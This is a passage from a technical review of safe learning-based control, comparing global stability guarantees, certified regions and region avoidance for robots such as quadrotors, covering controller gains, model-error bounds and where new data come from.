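where h₁ and h₂ are the gains and d is the acceleration that the learned model fails to predict. If d is constant, the quadrotor settles at x = d/h₁. To stay within 0.1 metres of the desired height, it needs a gain h₁ of at least 10 when d is 1 m/s², but only 2 when the model reduces d to 0.2 m/s².

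Colombo and colleagues measure aggressiveness by how strongly the commanded thrust and torques change with the tracking error. For vertical motion, it equals m√(h₁² + h₂²), where m is the mass. For a 1 kg quadrotor with h₂ just large enough to prevent overshoot, the better model reduces aggressiveness from 11.8 to 3.5.

One controller subtracts the forces that a Gaussian process predicts and sets its gains from the bound on the remaining error. With high probability, its tracking error provably falls exponentially to within a chosen tolerance if that bound is small enough compared with the stability margin the gains provide.

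This guarantee is local, applying only if the quadrotor starts close enough to the planned trajectory and stays in a bounded set where the error bound holds. The theorem also assumes that the rule for choosing gains keeps them below a linear function of the error bound. With such a rule, aggressiveness falls with the error, but the theorem does not prove that low gains are always enough.

A controller with a global guarantee would have to dominate the model error at every state. Pauli and Barreau's simulations showed that inputs can become very large when a controller must enforce a fast decrease everywhere. A controller that avoids unreliable regions can use low gains because it keeps the system where the model error is small.

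### Where new data come from

An adaptive controller learns from the states the system passes through, including those far from the target. It needs no planned experiments, but it may have to enter a dangerous region to learn about it, as Ho and Doyle's controller does with its first jump. Colombo and colleagues instead collect data along the planned flight path by subtracting the known forces from the measured motion. More measurements can tighten the error bound near that path, and the controller can then lower its gains.

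Methods that certify a region, such as the one by Berkenkamp and colleagues, take measurements inside it and use them to extend its boundary.

A system that avoids the regions where its model is poor collects little or no data from them. MOReL collects no new data. A planner that uses a trusted domain collects new measurements as it runs, but mostly from states its model already describes well.

In the scalar example, such measurements extend the domain only slightly. The engineer starts with data from |x| ≤ 1 and adds measurements at the edge after each run, but keeps the linear model. The model error grows towards the edge, so the planner needs a wider safety margin there. The range of states that plans can use grows from about 1.07 to about 1.10 and then stops, however many measurements the engineer adds. Beyond that point, the error is so large that no choice of radius leaves room for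 a plan. To go further, the engineer has to refit the model with a cubic term or, like the methods that certify a region, account for the controller's stability margin.

A robot that avoids unreliable regions collects no data there, so its model of them does not improve unless another part of the system explores. That may be acceptable for a robot that always repeats the same movement. If the robot's tasks change, each new task may require data that avoidance would never have collected. CMAX++ and the active learning method of LaGrassa and colleagues both give up some protection to gain such information.

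### The three positions compared

| | Global stability | Certified region | Region avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | The system converges from every starting state | The system converges from every state in the region, often with high probability | The system stays near its plan or its data, but need not converge |
| Assumption | The equations have a known form, or the error is smaller than the controller's margin at every state | An error bound holds throughout the region | An error bound holds near the data, and the controller can keep the system there |
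| Data | A few measurements if the form is known; no finite number is enough otherwise | Measurements across the region and, to enlarge it, at its edge | Dense measurements along the routes, including small deviations from them |
| Computation | A proof by hand, or semidefinite programming for polynomial systems; no general algorithm for equations with sines | One verification, exponential in the number of states in the worst case | Cheap checks at every step; exponential if the engineer also proves that the system can stay near the data |
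| Performance | Often high gains and large inputs | No operation outside the region | Refusal of safe actions and of targets outside the data |
| If the assumption fails | The system may diverge from states that the proof covered | The region may contain states from which the system diverges | The system may leave its data, after which the guarantee no longer applies |
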